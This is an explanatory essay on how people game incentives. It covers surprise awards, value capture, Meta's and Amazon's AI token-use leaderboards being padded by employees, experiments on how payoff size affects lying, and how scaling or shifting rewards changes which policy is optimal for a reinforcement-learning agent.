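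The study covered 4,007 newcomers. In the month after the award, 42% of recipients were active, compared with 35% of the others, and 36% edited articles, compared with 32%. Recipients were still more likely to be active in each of the four quarters that followed, so a picture with no monetary value can change behaviour for a year in a direction the organization wants.

Gallus counted newcomers as active if they made at least one edit in the month. This would be an easy target for anyone who knew about it, but the newcomers did not know that Gallus was measuring them. Gallus avoided using the number of edits as an outcome because one person may write an entire article and save it once, while another saves after every corrected comma. The award could also have lowered the number by making newcomers follow Wikipedia's request to save less often.

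The first award given after the work is done is surely harder to game, since nobody can aim for a prize they have never heard of. This advantage shrinks as the award is repeated. The Edelweiss had a second and a third level, which a group of experienced editors awarded to earlier winners, so a newcomer who had won the first level had a reason to try to impress them. Experienced editors can spot trivial edits better than an automatic edit counter can, but they may also favour friends or respond to flattery. Drawing winners at random prevents favouritism, but Gallus could not do this for the higher levels, because first-level winners who worked for the next one and missed it might have become discouraged.

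Surprise awards also can't guide people's behavior in advance, and they can backfire. *The demotivating effect (and unintended message) of awards* (Robinson, Gallus and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment with 15,329 students in grades 6 to 12 in the western United States. Some learned in advance that they could earn an award for perfect attendance in a given month, and others received a surprise award for perfect attendance in a month that had already passed. The promised award had no effect on average. The surprise award lowered attendance afterwards, apparently because students took it to mean that they had attended more than their classmates and more than the school expected.

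The Wikipedia award may have made newcomers feel that they belonged, while the school award may have made students feel that they could relax. But both experiments measured how much people took part, not how often they cheated. The argument that surprise awards reduce gaming is therefore based on how such awards work rather than on a direct comparison with awards that have published thresholds.

### When the score replaces the aim

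The laundry workers who arrived four minutes late knew what punctuality was and chose to meet the rule instead, but other people seem to lose sight of the difference between a goal and its measure. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes a couple, John and Shelley, on a long holiday in Europe with a friend. The couple refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps for their Fitbits, and they cancelled dinners when they had not yet reached the day's target.

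In what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture, a person starts with rich and subtle values, such as an interest in health, and enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number. The simplified version then comes to dominate their reasoning. Nguyen's examples of such numbers include grade averages, citation rates and likes on Twitter. Nguyen thinks they dominate because they are clear, which makes them easier to reason with in private and to defend in public.

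Nguyen objects that people who are captured in this way stop working out for themselves, from experience, what they care about, and instead "buy [their] values off the rack". A summary of a talk by Nguyen at Ohio State University adds that the numbers usually serve an outside institution's interests, such as easy administration.

This account suggests why a tiny reward could attract enormous effort. The step count never became more valuable, in money or otherwise, but it gained relative weight because the opera and the dinner no longer counted for much beside it. The account also separates effort from cheating. John and Shelley really did walk their steps, yet chasing the number defeated part of the purpose of the holiday. The Hacktoberfest spammers, by contrast, cheated but probably didn't come to believe that adding "Great Work" to a page was good programming.

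One objection is that people often adopt a simple score on purpose, because their richer aims are hard to act on. Moldon and colleagues studied about 1,600 developers who signed up for challenges to write code on 100 days in a row. Many stopped within five days of reaching 100, both before and after GitHub removed its counters. Someone who wants to learn programming but tends to put it off may do better with a crude target than with a subtle idea of mastery, and dropping the target after reaching it looks more like self-control than capture. Nguyen can accept much of this. According to a library summary, Nguyen's article discusses how to balance the standardized measures that institutions need against values people fit to themselves, so it does not reject scores altogether.

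The objection is more serious for anyone who tries to diagnose value capture from behaviour. Nguyen only guesses that John and Shelley never consciously decided to put steps first. Perhaps they had thought about it and cared more about their fitness than about opera. To tell value capture from a considered choice, a researcher would have to ask people what they would give up for a score before they start using it, while they use it, and after it is removed. GitHub's removal of the counters came close to such a test, but nobody had asked the developers beforehand what they wanted from their work.

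## Company leaderboards for AI token use

A language model reads and writes text in pieces called tokens, each about three quarters of a word long. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* reports that in the spring of 2026 technology executives promoted heavy token use as the mark of a good employee. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer paid $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. Huang had a financial interest in promoting token use, since Nvidia profits when companies use more AI.

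Employers also had a practical reason to count tokens. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), a memo by an Amazon vice-president, says that it is best to judge engineers by long-term outcomes, but that these can arrive late and are hard to measure or to separate from other trends. Token counts are available immediately, and they also gave managers a way to push people to try the tools. In *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026), Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, says that most people will not try something new without an incentive, but warns that people who expect to succeed by using more of a resource will use more of it. Employees who did so were "tokenmaxxing", and some no longer cared whether the tokens produced anything useful.

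### The boards at Meta and Amazon

An employee at Meta built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, named after Anthropic's AI model Claude. It tracked token use by more than 85,000 employees, listed the top 250 and awarded titles such as "Token Legend" and "Cache Wizard". Munis, citing The Information, put total use at more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days and the top user's at 281 billion. Some employees left AI agents running for hours to raise their totals.

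The board closed two days after the press reports. A notice on it said that it was meant to be "a fun way for people to look at tokens" and was closing because someone had shared its data outside the company. Meta said that the employee who ran the board had decided to close it and that the company had not asked them to.

Neither statement mentioned waste. That complaint comes from unnamed engineers who spoke to Gergely for *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers. They said that people at the top of the board were producing throwaway work, which was obvious from their prompts. One long-serving engineer suspected that Meta had wanted the extra use all along, because records of people working with AI can help train its next coding model. If so, the padding partly served Meta's purpose, although prompts that nobody meant seriously would probably make poor training material.

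Amazon's leaderboard, KiroRank, ranked employees by their activity on Kiro, the company's AI coding assistant, and came with internal badges. In May 2026 the Financial Times reported that some employees were giving AI agents trivial tasks to climb the rankings. Amazon shut the leaderboard down on 29 May. Several employees admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated. Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026) describes one who started cheating after hearing in a performance review that they were not using AI enough. Workers could automate prompts unrelated to their jobs, and this employee called refining the method "the most fun I've had at work".

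Amazon announced that the board had achieved its goal of making people aware of AI tools. A spokesperson said that employees had created it as a trial without formal approval, and the company told Fortune (2026) that only some employees had used it. Unnamed employees said that it was open to everyone in the company. Some of them suspected that management really wanted to stop the waste, and they were probably right. Senior vice-president Dave Treadwell told staff that the board had created extra costs and asked them not to "use AI just for the sake of using AI", according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*, which also relays the Financial Times.

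Terkowitz's memo, published on 27 October, made this into general guidance. It calls token counts and similar metrics "deeply flawed" and warns that treating them as targets could raise costs. Under the memo, engineers who find that AI doesn't help with a task should document why and tell their manager. But the memo also says the metrics correlate well with useful output. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the memo encourages managers to compare their heaviest and lightest users, and calls it "appropriate" for employees to use the metrics, with care, when thinking about their careers.

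Token use may well correlate with output, because engineers who get a lot done with AI will tend to use a lot of tokens. But using more tokens does not necessarily get more done, and rewarding token use as if it did is an example of the causal variant of Goodhart's law. The correlation should also weaken as more people pad their totals.

### What the padding cost, and who paid

The sums in the press are large, but they don't show much about how hard anyone tried. At $5 per million tokens, the price Munis uses, the top Meta user's total would have cost $1.4 million, and the whole company's about $300 million. Gergely puts the company's total at $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, which implies an average of about $15 per million tokens, and thinks discounts could have brought it down to somewhere above $100 million. The estimates of the company's bill therefore differ by a factor of up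 to nine, not counting the uncertainty about how much of it was waste.

No reliable figure exists for the share of tokens wasted. Padding cost Meta $10 million if it made up a tenth of the tokens and the total bill was $100 million, or $450 million if it made up half and Meta paid list prices. A very high individual total does not prove gaming, because it includes useful work. OpenAI's heaviest user reportedly used 210 billion tokens in one week in March, averaging more than three times as many per day as Meta's top user, but an AI company has plenty of real work for agents.

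Meta paid the token bill, whatever its size, and employees may have put very little effort into the exploit. An employee who leaves an agent running overnight gives up only the few minutes it takes to start it. The French students spent their own wages to buy a better rank, so an employee who spent a million dollars of Meta's money may have wanted the title less than those students wanted their rank. Hacktoberfest was similar in that spammers did a lot of damage with very little work.

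Some people gave up more than a few minutes. A Microsoft engineer told Gergely they had asked an AI for answers that were already in the documentation, which took ten times as long as looking them up. They also had the AI build prototypes of features that nobody intended to use, and gave it tasks that would have been much faster by hand. The engineer gave up useful work, although Microsoft was paying for the hours. The Amazon employee who kept improving an automated method must have spent time on it too, but apparently enjoyed it.

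A few workers may even have spent their own money. *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026), a commentary published on the Chinese business site Huxiu, says that some Chinese companies leave employees to buy their own AI subscriptions, which can cost 2,000 yuan a month, about a month's rent in Shanghai. The author heard this from a friend, who had heard it about other companies. Even if this is true, people who pay for a subscription to keep up with AI may not be using it to inflate their token counts.

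### Was the reward symbolic?

A title like "Token Legend" has no cash value, but a manager may be looking at the token count behind it. The leaderboards therefore may differ from the experiments in which people paid for a rank that earned them nothing, where a taste for status is the natural explanation. Employees may also have wanted to impress their managers.

Meta's head of personnel had told employees that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" in 2026, and a new review system offered the best performers bonuses of 200% or more. An employee who cannot easily demonstrate impact can at least point to a high token count, though the two are not the same. Amazon told employees that token use would not affect their reviews. Several told the Financial Times they thought managers were watching it anyway, and the employee who cheated after a review had some reason to think so. Another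 Amazon worker told Big Technology that employees who did not use AI for documents while their teammates did would end up in the company's performance-management system for failing to keep up.

The stated stakes at Amazon were therefore zero, but some employees did not believe this. Even a slight suspicion could justify padding their token counts. If an employee thinks a low count brings a 1% chance of losing a year's salary of $200,000, avoiding that risk is worth $2,000, and starting an agent takes only a minute. Becker's theory of crime can explain this case because the reward is large once it includes keeping a job.

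In a lawsuit against Meta, 26 employees make the stronger claim that token counts helped determine who lost their jobs. *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the plaintiffs had all taken protected leave and were among about 8,000 people Meta chose to lay off. In their complaint, they say that Meta used "AI token-usage dashboards", keystroke monitoring and performance rankings to choose whom to lay off, and that people on leave could not accumulate such scores. According to Carrier Management (2026), a trade publication for insurers, the plaintiffs also said that performance reviews depended partly on employees' adoption of AI.

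Meta says that people made all the decisions. The company has denied considering employees' AI usage when choosing people for layoffs or conducting reviews, according to Wiessner's Reuters analysis, *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you*. Judge William Orrick refused in July to halt the layoffs because the plaintiffs "were not in the rooms where it happened" and had no evidence to rebut the denial. In August, Orrick said that they were also unlikely to win a longer-lasting order and that their claims probably belonged in arbitration, according to *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* (Miller, 2026). Arbitration is confidential, so the public may never learn whether token counts affected the decisions.

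The suit came three months after Claudeonomics closed, so it cannot have motivated anyone on that leaderboard. Whether its allegations are true also makes no difference to how employees behaved in the spring, when Gergely found Meta's developers worried about looming layoffs. According to Huxiu's commentary, the employee-built leaderboard should not be treated as a tool for layoffs, but any visible count becomes a threat once a company starts cutting jobs.

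### Coerced players and willing ones

Adrian Hon, a game designer who worked on the running game *Zombies, Run!*, criticizes "coercive gamification" in mssv's *If You Can't Win, Cheat*, an essay written during the COVID-19 pandemic. The essay uses the term for systems in which an employer, insurer or government ties a score to money or punishment and people cannot realistically opt out. Hon argues that when livelihoods depend on winning, the game trains people to cheat, and its designers deserve most of the blame.

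One of Hon's examples is the electronic logging of truck drivers' hours in the United States. Drivers used to keep paper logs, which some falsified. After electronic devices replaced these logs, more drivers complied with the limits on hours, but a 2019 study found no evidence of fewer accidents. Drivers at small firms seem to have sped more to make up the lost time. The devices prevented one form of cheating but did not reduce the pressure to earn. By the same reasoning, closing a leaderboard will not stop people from padding their token counts if they still think they could lose their job over a low count.

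People who want status should aim for the top of a leaderboard, while people who fear being fired only need to stay away from the bottom. The Microsoft engineer, who was fairly new at the company, only wanted to avoid being seen as someone who "uses too little AI" and was not trying to get on the leaderboard. An engineer at the software company Salesforce told Gergely that a small program on employees' computers displayed a minimum expected spend, recently $100 on one AI coding tool and $70 on another. Employees could also look up what any colleague had spent, and many aimed slightly above the average, which looks much more like fear than ambition.

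Fear of this sort can still greatly increase total use, because the average rises as people try to stay above it. If everyone aims for 10% above last month's average, use triples in a year, even if nobody is trying to top the leaderboard.

Pressure to look busy doesn't explain the top of Meta's board. Average use there was about 700 million tokens per employee, and the leader used around 400 times that, far more than anyone would need to look busy. A large real project, the hope of a bonus or the wish to be a Token Legend might account for that total. Many of the comments on Amazon's shutdown announcement asked for KiroRank to come back, which people would be unlikely to do if they had taken part only out of fear. The Amazon employee who cheated after a poor review seems to have started under pressure and carried on for fun.

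Hon's own stories show that people also cheat when nothing depends on the game. Hon stands up one minute before the hour and stays up for two minutes, so that an Apple Watch gives credit for standing in both hours, and admits that the reward is "meaningless". A friend's mother and mother-in-law played a phone game in which one person draws an object and the other guesses it. To keep their streak, they wrote the word "rose" instead of drawing one. Hon's argument is more convincing as a claim that high stakes make cheating more common and easier to excuse. Evidence from the token boards cannot confirm even that, because nobody has compared similar employees whose jobs did and did not seem to depend on the count.

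A company could test whether employees pad their token use to impress colleagues or to protect their jobs by hiding the ranking from colleagues in some teams while managers still see the numbers. Only padding to protect a job should then continue. Amazon came close to this test when it closed KiroRank but kept monitoring token use to understand costs. However, Treadwell's appeal made the result harder to interpret, because a very high count could now look bad to a manager. Any fall in use might have come from the loss of the ranking or from a new fear of seeming wasteful.

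Shopify, which makes online-shopping software, also changed too much at once to show why people padded their token use. It renamed its leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition, set up automatic cut-offs for sudden jumps in spending, and had its head of engineering ask the heaviest users what they were working on. Gergely thinks this worked, mainly on the word of the head of engineering. Asking people about their work makes padding embarrassing whatever their motive, so it may be a good remedy even though it cannot reveal the motive. These changes did not stop every kind of waste. In September, Shopify's chief executive complained that some workers were sending colleagues "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code that took other people's time to review.

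## Whether larger payoffs make people cheat more

No company has tested whether employees pad their token counts more when a high count is worth more. Laboratory researchers can run that kind of test on lying by giving similar people the same chance to lie and randomly assigning them a possible gain of either a few cents or twenty dollars. These tasks measure the exploit rate, not exploit effort. In most of them, raising the payoff makes little difference.

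### Four ways to detect lying

Researchers mostly use four tasks. The coin-flip task is the private toss from the opening section. In the die-roll task, participants also report a result that only they have seen, but the payment usually rises with the number reported, such as from $1 for a one to $6 for a six. The experimenter cannot tell whether any one person lied, but can compare the group's reports with what chance would produce. Fair rolls average 3.5, so a large group that reports an average of 4.24 must include some liars.

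The share of people who report the lowest number gives a rough estimate of how many lied. An honest group would report a one about 17% of the time, and nobody gains by falsely reporting a one. If only 8% report it, about half of those who rolled a one must have claimed a better number. This probably overstates lying in the whole group, because people who roll a one have the most to gain from it.

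In the matrix task, participants search a series of grids, each containing twelve numbers such as 4.56, for the two numbers that add up to exactly 10. Most run out of time before finishing. Participants then count their own solutions and pay themselves accordingly. The experimenter either compares their claims with the scores of a group whose work was checked, or secretly uses a code to match each claim to the original sheet. Some false claims are honest mistakes, since people can miscount or think a wrong pair is right.

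The sender–receiver game adds a second player whom a lie can hurt. The sender knows how much each of two options pays each player and sends the receiver a message such as "Option A will earn you more money." The receiver, who doesn't know the payoffs, then chooses an option for both players. The experimenter can see which messages are false, but some senders try to deceive by telling the truth because they expect the receiver not to believe them.

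To compare the tasks, Gerlach and colleagues calculated how far each group's claims went beyond honesty, as a share of how far they could have gone:

M = (m − t) / (t_max − t)

Here m is the average report, t is the average honest people would report, and t_max is the highest possible report. A die-roll average of 4.24 gives 0.74/2.5, or about 30%. Their meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, covers 558 experiments, although its abstract lists 565 experiments and 44,050 choices.

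| Task | Average overclaiming (M) | Estimated share of liars | Effect of randomly assigned higher payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 31% | 30% | None detected |
| Die roll | 30% | 52% | None detected |
| Matrix | 17% | 48% | None detected |
| Sender–receiver | 51% | 51% | More lying |

### What happens when the payoff rises

The last column comes from 33 studies that randomly assigned people to a lower or a higher payoff and kept everything else the same. Gerlach and colleagues found that neither the dollar difference between the two payoffs nor their ratio predicted the change in lying. They conclude that something other than the size of the reward must explain the effect in sender–receiver games.

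The abstract nevertheless lists "reward magnitude" among the factors on which dishonesty depends. This claim draws on a second analysis, which compared all the experiments with each other. Each extra dollar of possible gain was associated with about one percentage point more false messages in sender–receiver games and about half a point more overclaiming in coin-flip tasks. Die-roll and matrix tasks showed no such link. But experiments that pay more may also differ in their participants, country or instructions. The link in coin-flip tasks disappeared in the studies that assigned payoffs at random. Those studies are better evidence of cause and effect, and they support an effect of payoffs in only one of the four tasks.

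Le Maux, Masclet and Necker (2021) point out in *Monetary Incentives and the Contagion of Unethical Behavior* that lying in that task also changes how much the sender earns compared with another person. Gerlach and colleagues found that the share of false messages fell by about one percentage point for each extra dollar the receiver stood to lose, roughly cancelling the effect of an extra dollar for the sender. Raising only the sender's gain should therefore lead to more lying than raising both the sender's gain and the receiver's loss by the same amount.

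For tasks without a victim, *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) covers the widest range of payoffs. Abeler and colleagues later expanded its collection to 90 studies with more than 44,000 people in 47 countries. The possible gain from lying ran from a few cents to $50, a 500-fold range, and they report that behaviour did not change across it. In a typical experiment with a top payment of $1, people took home an average of 62 cents, when honest reports would have earned them about 50. Most of this evidence also comes from comparing different experiments, but it agrees with the randomized studies.

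People may respond more to payoffs when nobody could find out that they lied. According to Le Maux and colleagues, Kajackaite and Gneezy (2017) found that lying increased with the payoff once participants no longer had to worry about being exposed as liars. Some experiments rule out exposure by asking people to predict a die roll silently and then say whether they were right, so even a hidden camera filming the die could not reveal a lie.

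Le Maux and colleagues showed 560 people in Rennes six boxes on a screen, which hid the numbers one to six in random order. In each of 20 rounds, participants opened a box and reported its number. The computer recorded the number they saw, so the researchers could detect every lie, although the instructions promised anonymity and no penalties. Depending on the group, reports paid between 10 and 60 cents, between €1 and €6, or between €4 and €24.

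Among participants who learned nothing about other people's honesty, 32.5% lied in an average round at the lowest payoffs, 31.6% at ten times those payoffs and 20% at forty times. The share of people who never lied was 36% at the lowest payoffs and 48% at the highest. Participants may have lied less at the highest payoffs because they worried more about being exposed when they claimed €24, felt grateful for the generous pay or felt bad about costing the experimenter so much. Le Maux and colleagues say they cannot separate these explanations.

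### Weighing the gain against the cost of lying

These experiments carry no punishment, so the probability of conviction in Becker's formula is zero. A person who cared only about money would then claim the maximum every time, whether it was 60 cents or €24. The simplest economic model is therefore consistent with the finding that lying does not depend on the payoff. But it also predicts that everyone will lie, and many people tell the truth.

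Economists therefore add a cost of lying. In the model that Le Maux and colleagues use, a person lies if

U(xn) − U(xm) > k + V(xn) − β

The honest report pays m and the lie pays n, and the experimenter multiplies all payoffs by x. U is the person's utility from money, k is a fixed moral penalty, and V is a reputational penalty that grows with the sum claimed. β is the share of other people the person believes are lying, and a higher β makes a lie easier to justify.

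The effect of raising x depends on how these costs vary between people and how fast they grow. The table below gives the share of liars in four invented groups, where G is the gain from lying, in dollars.

| Cost of lying in the group | G = $1 | G = $10 | G = $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed for each person, spread evenly from $0 to $100 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 20% have no cost, 60% would never lie, and 20% have a fixed cost spread evenly from $0 to $100 | 20.2% | 22% | 30% |
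| Proportional to the gain: below G for 30% of people, above G for the rest | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 70% would never lie; for the others the cost is G²/L, with L spread evenly from $0 to $100 | 29.7% | 27% | 15% |

Payoffs matter a great deal in the first group but hardly matter between $1 and $10 in the second, because most people in it always lie or never do. Even if the experimenter could see every lie, a study would need about 8,000 people at each payoff to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between lying rates of 20.2% and 22%. Many experiments that found no effect of payoff size could therefore have missed a small one.

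People in the third group also lie equally often at every payoff, but for a different reason: their discomfort grows in proportion to the payoff. Someone who finds lying as unpleasant as losing 60 cents per dollar gained comes out 40 cents ahead on a $1 lie and $20 ahead on a $50 lie, so this person lies at both payoffs. Someone who finds it as unpleasant as losing $1.50 per dollar gained never lies. Raising the payoff changes the scale of the reward but not the weight of the money relative to the discomfort, so each person's choice stays the same.

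In the fourth group, the cost grows faster than the gain. For a person with L = 20, a $10 lie costs $5 and is worth telling, but a $50 lie costs $125 and is not. The drop in lying at the highest payoffs in Rennes fits this pattern.

The presence of some people who always lie and others who never do can explain only part of why cheating changes little as payoffs grow. In Rennes, about half of the participants lied in some rounds and told the truth in others, and only 5% to 13% lied at every opportunity. Abeler and colleagues found that fewer than one person in 20 always claimed the winning side in repeated coin tosses.

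The people who lied only sometimes did so more often when they saw a low number. At the lowest payoffs, the share who lied was 29.5 percentage points higher after a one than after a five. With payoffs forty times as high, the difference was almost the same, at 28.4 points. Le Maux and colleagues infer that participants cared more about how far their number was from a six than about its value in euros. This suggests that people judged the gain relative to the other payoffs on offer, which would also make them insensitive to the overall size of the payoffs.

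Fear of looking like a liar probably matters too. In one experiment, Abeler and colleagues had participants draw from an urn and raised the chance of an honest win from 10% to 60%, which made a claim to have won less suspicious. The share who lied rose by almost 30 percentage points. In another experiment, people overclaimed less when the computer recorded the true result. Abeler and colleagues conclude that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest. They found no support for a term like β, because people's own reports did not change when their beliefs about others' reports were shifted by more than 20 points.

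A flat average can also hide opposite reactions. Hilbig and Thielmann (2017) tested the same people at different payoffs, some above €100, and found that the size of the incentive mattered. Le Maux and colleagues summarize the study as showing that some people do not respond to payoffs, some lie more as payoffs rise, and others lie less. If 20 of 100 people start lying when the payoff rises and another 20 stop, the exploit rate stays the same even though 40 people have changed their behaviour.

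### Lost wallets with more and less money

The best-known evidence that more money can make people more honest comes from a field experiment. *Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) describes how research assistants turned in 17,303 wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. Each time, an assistant handed a wallet to an employee at the counter of a bank, theatre, post office, hotel or public office, claimed to have found it in the street, asked the employee to take care of it, and left. The wallets were transparent and held a key, a grocery list and business cards with an email address. Some also held the equivalent of $13.45 in local currency.

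Employees contacted the owner of 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also tested wallets containing $94.15. The contact rate in those countries rose from 46% without money to 61% with the smaller sum and 72% with the larger one.

The comparison between the two sums is better evidence than the comparison with empty wallets, because keeping either sum means keeping somebody's money. Keeping an empty wallet saves the employee only the time it takes to write an email, so many of those who did not report one were probably careless rather than dishonest.

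According to Cohn and colleagues, an employee who keeps the wallet gains the money and avoids the effort of reporting it, but may feel sorry for the owner and may feel like a thief. To test whether employees cared about the owner, the researchers left the key, which was useful only to the owner, out of some wallets. Employees were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report wallets with a key. In surveys, people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money, but the key did not reliably change that feeling.

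Suppose an employee would keep $13.45 but return $94.15. Keeping the larger sum would gain them $80.70 more, so their concern for the owner and reluctance to feel like a thief must together have grown by more than that, as they do in the fourth group in the table. The reporting rate rose from 61% to 72%, so at least about 11% of employees must be like this.

The researchers found that security cameras, witnesses and differences in American lost-property laws did not explain the results. People did not expect a larger finder's fee for a fuller wallet. When the team collected some of the reported wallets, more than 98% of the money was still there.

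Most people did not predict this result. On average, 299 members of the public predicted that Americans would report 73% of the empty wallets, 65% of those with $13.45 and 55% of those with $94.15. A group of 279 leading academic economists did somewhat better, but 49% expected reporting to fall as the sum rose, and only 29% expected it to increase.

The study covers people who received a wallet at work from an assistant who claimed to have found it. Scientific American notes that it cannot show what passersby do with wallets they find in the street. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website, suggests that the assistant may have inspired honesty by visibly choosing not to keep the wallet. This could help explain why larger sums made a difference, even though the assistant did the same thing every time, because handing in $94 sets a more impressive example than handing in a key.

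### How reliable the evidence is

Gerlach and colleagues found signs of publication bias, the tendency to publish striking results and leave others unpublished, in almost all their measures of dishonesty. Bartoš (2024), in *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, examined 286 statistical tests from 99 of the articles in their meta-analysis and found that about two thirds were statistically significant. Bartoš estimates from the distribution of those results that about 8% of all tests run, including unpublished ones, would have been significant, and that exact repetitions of the significant studies would succeed about 38% of the time. In 11 of the 61 articles with more than one test, the results were too uniform to be likely without selective reporting.

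Bartoš coded all the tests alone, but replacing a quarter of them with simulated results from well-designed studies barely changed the estimates. The analysis covers the whole field and does not identify which results about payoffs are wrong. If researchers prefer to publish significant effects, the effect in sender–receiver games is probably exaggerated. That preference cannot easily explain why the other three tasks show no effect, though small samples can.

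Fraud is a separate concern in research on dishonesty, where Bartoš points to a series of allegations of fabricated data, retractions and several failed replications, though some replications succeeded. Findings from many independent teams, such as that many people pass up easy money, are less vulnerable to fraud than a striking result from a single laboratory.

Joe, Leif and Uri (2023) object to averaging studies as different as these in *Meaningless Means #3*, a post on the blog Data Colada. In one experiment in the collection, 12 Franciscan nuns rolled a die and apparently did not lie in their own favour. In another, people who reported the winning side of a coin got a Lindt chocolate, which some may not have wanted. The chocolate experiment ran in 16 countries under three conditions, so it counts as 48 of the 163 coin-flip experiments. Counting it once would raise the average share of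 liars in coin-flip tasks from 30% to 35%.

The bloggers also found coding errors and some very noisy estimates. In one group of 60 people, the meta-analysis put the share of liars at 100% because nobody reported the lowest result, which only about four people would be expected to get. Gerlach and colleagues corrected the errors and replied that this only changed the difference between die-roll and coin-flip tasks from 22 to 20 percentage points.

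The objection most weakens the comparison of payoffs across all experiments, because studies with low payoffs may also have had unusual participants, such as nuns. It matters less for the 33 studies that varied the payoff at random, because each compared similar people doing the same task. But an average over those studies combines increases of a few cents with increases of many dollars, so there may be no single effect of a higher payoff to estimate.

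The stakes are also small compared with those at work. An employee who thinks they might lose their job over a low token count may have thousands of dollars to gain from padding it, while the largest gain in the collection by Abeler and colleagues was $50. The few experiments with larger sums leave it unclear how stakes above that affect cheating. Hilbig and Thielmann found that payoffs mattered, and *High stakes* has the subtitle "a little more cheating, a lot less charity". Le Maux and colleagues cite work by Balasubramanian and others in which dishonesty first rose and then fell as the stakes increased. A flat response between ten cents and $50 is therefore weak evidence of how people would respond to a $10,000 bribe.

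### When a small payment does worse than none

Even if the size of a payoff often matters little, an experiment on honest effort suggests that a tiny payment does not work as well as a large one. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) found that people offered a small payment for each correct answer performed worse than people offered none. Among those who were paid, higher pay led to better performance.

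*Pay Enough*, an earlier draft by Gneezy and Rustichini (1998), describes the design. At the University of Haifa, 160 students had 45 minutes to answer 50 questions from a university admissions test. The researchers chose questions that depended mostly on effort. Everyone received 60 Israeli shekels for turning up. The students were split into four groups of 40, and each group earned a different additional amount per correct answer: 0, 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels. At 0.1 shekels per answer, a perfect score added only 5 shekels.

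The median student answered 24 questions correctly at 0.1 shekels and 37 at 1 shekel, according to a re-analysis quoted by Decision Science News. Students within the same group differed by more than this. In each of the two better-paid groups, the best student answered 34 more questions correctly than the worst. With only 40 students in a group, the gap between the small payment and no payment is less certain than the paper's title suggests.

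Dessi and Rustichini (2011) describe the explanation that Gneezy and Rustichini favoured, which is that students infer the purpose of the activity from the payment rule. Without a payment per answer, they may see the test as a favour to the researcher or a challenge. When they are paid per answer, they see it as paid work and notice how badly it pays. This would explain why going from nothing to 0.1 shekels per answer reduced effort, while going from 0.1 to 1 increased it.

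It may also explain why a medal or a rank can motivate people when a few cents do not. A payment of 0.1 shekels puts an obviously low price on an answer, but a top rank has no price for people to compare with their effort. Symbolic rewards and very small payments may therefore have opposite effects, even when both have almost no cash value.

People who set incentives do not seem to realize that small payments can worsen performance. Gneezy and Rustichini asked 53 other students to act as employers, who would earn 1 shekel for each question that a test-taker answered correctly. They could give the test-taker 0.1 shekels of this or keep it all. The vast majority thought that the small payment would improve performance, so they were willing to pay it.

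Small payments can also fail to prevent cheating. In an online experiment, *Auditing with Rewards for Honesty and Punishments for Cheating* (2025) tested random checks that rewarded people found to be honest. Small rewards had no effect or backfired. A small chance of a large reward reduced cheating, but only when combined with punishments for cheaters.

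## When reward scale matters to a maximizing agent, and when it does not

A programmer can multiply all of an artificial agent's rewards by the same positive number, which changes their scale but not their relative weights. If the agent simply maximizes its return, this has no effect on which policy is best, but even a small change in the relative weights can change which policy is best. Experimenters can't separate scale from relative weight this way when they bribe people, because they can double the bribe but not the discomfort of taking it.

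### Multiplying every reward

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) uses a self-driving car to show how rewards rank behaviour. A safe trip returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. Risky driving that ends safely nine times in ten and in a crash otherwise has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. Safe driving therefore ranks first, followed by risky driving, parking and crashing.

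If the designer multiplies every reward by 100, the four returns become 1,000, 400, 0 and −5,000, and the order stays the same. This holds in general because the return is a sum, so a common factor c comes out in front:

c·r₀ + γc·r₁ + γ²c·r₂ + … = c·G

If an exploit is the best policy when it earns a million points, it is still the best policy after the designer divides every reward by a billion.

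The factor has to be the same for every reward. If only the crash penalty changes, from −50 to −100, risky driving returns −1 and is worse than parking. The two are equally good at −90. Keeping the individual rewards in the same order is not enough either. Suppose one route collects two rewards of 1 and another collects a single reward of 3. Reducing the 3 to 1.5 leaves it the largest reward, but the first route now has the higher total.

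This result concerns which policy is best, not how quickly a program finds it. Many training methods make bigger adjustments when rewards are bigger, unless they rescale the rewards first, as group normalization does.

### Adding a constant to every step

In a task that never ends, adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change how policies rank. At a discount factor of 0.99, for example, one extra point per step adds 100 points to every policy's return.

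Adding a constant to every reward can change the ranking of policies when the agent has some control over how long an episode lasts. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, includes a task in which the agent can move back and forth between two positions until time runs out, or go to a third position, which ends the episode. In one version the reward is +1 for every step, so the best policy is to keep moving. The other version subtracts 2 from each reward, which makes every step worth −1, and the best policy is then to end the episode immediately.

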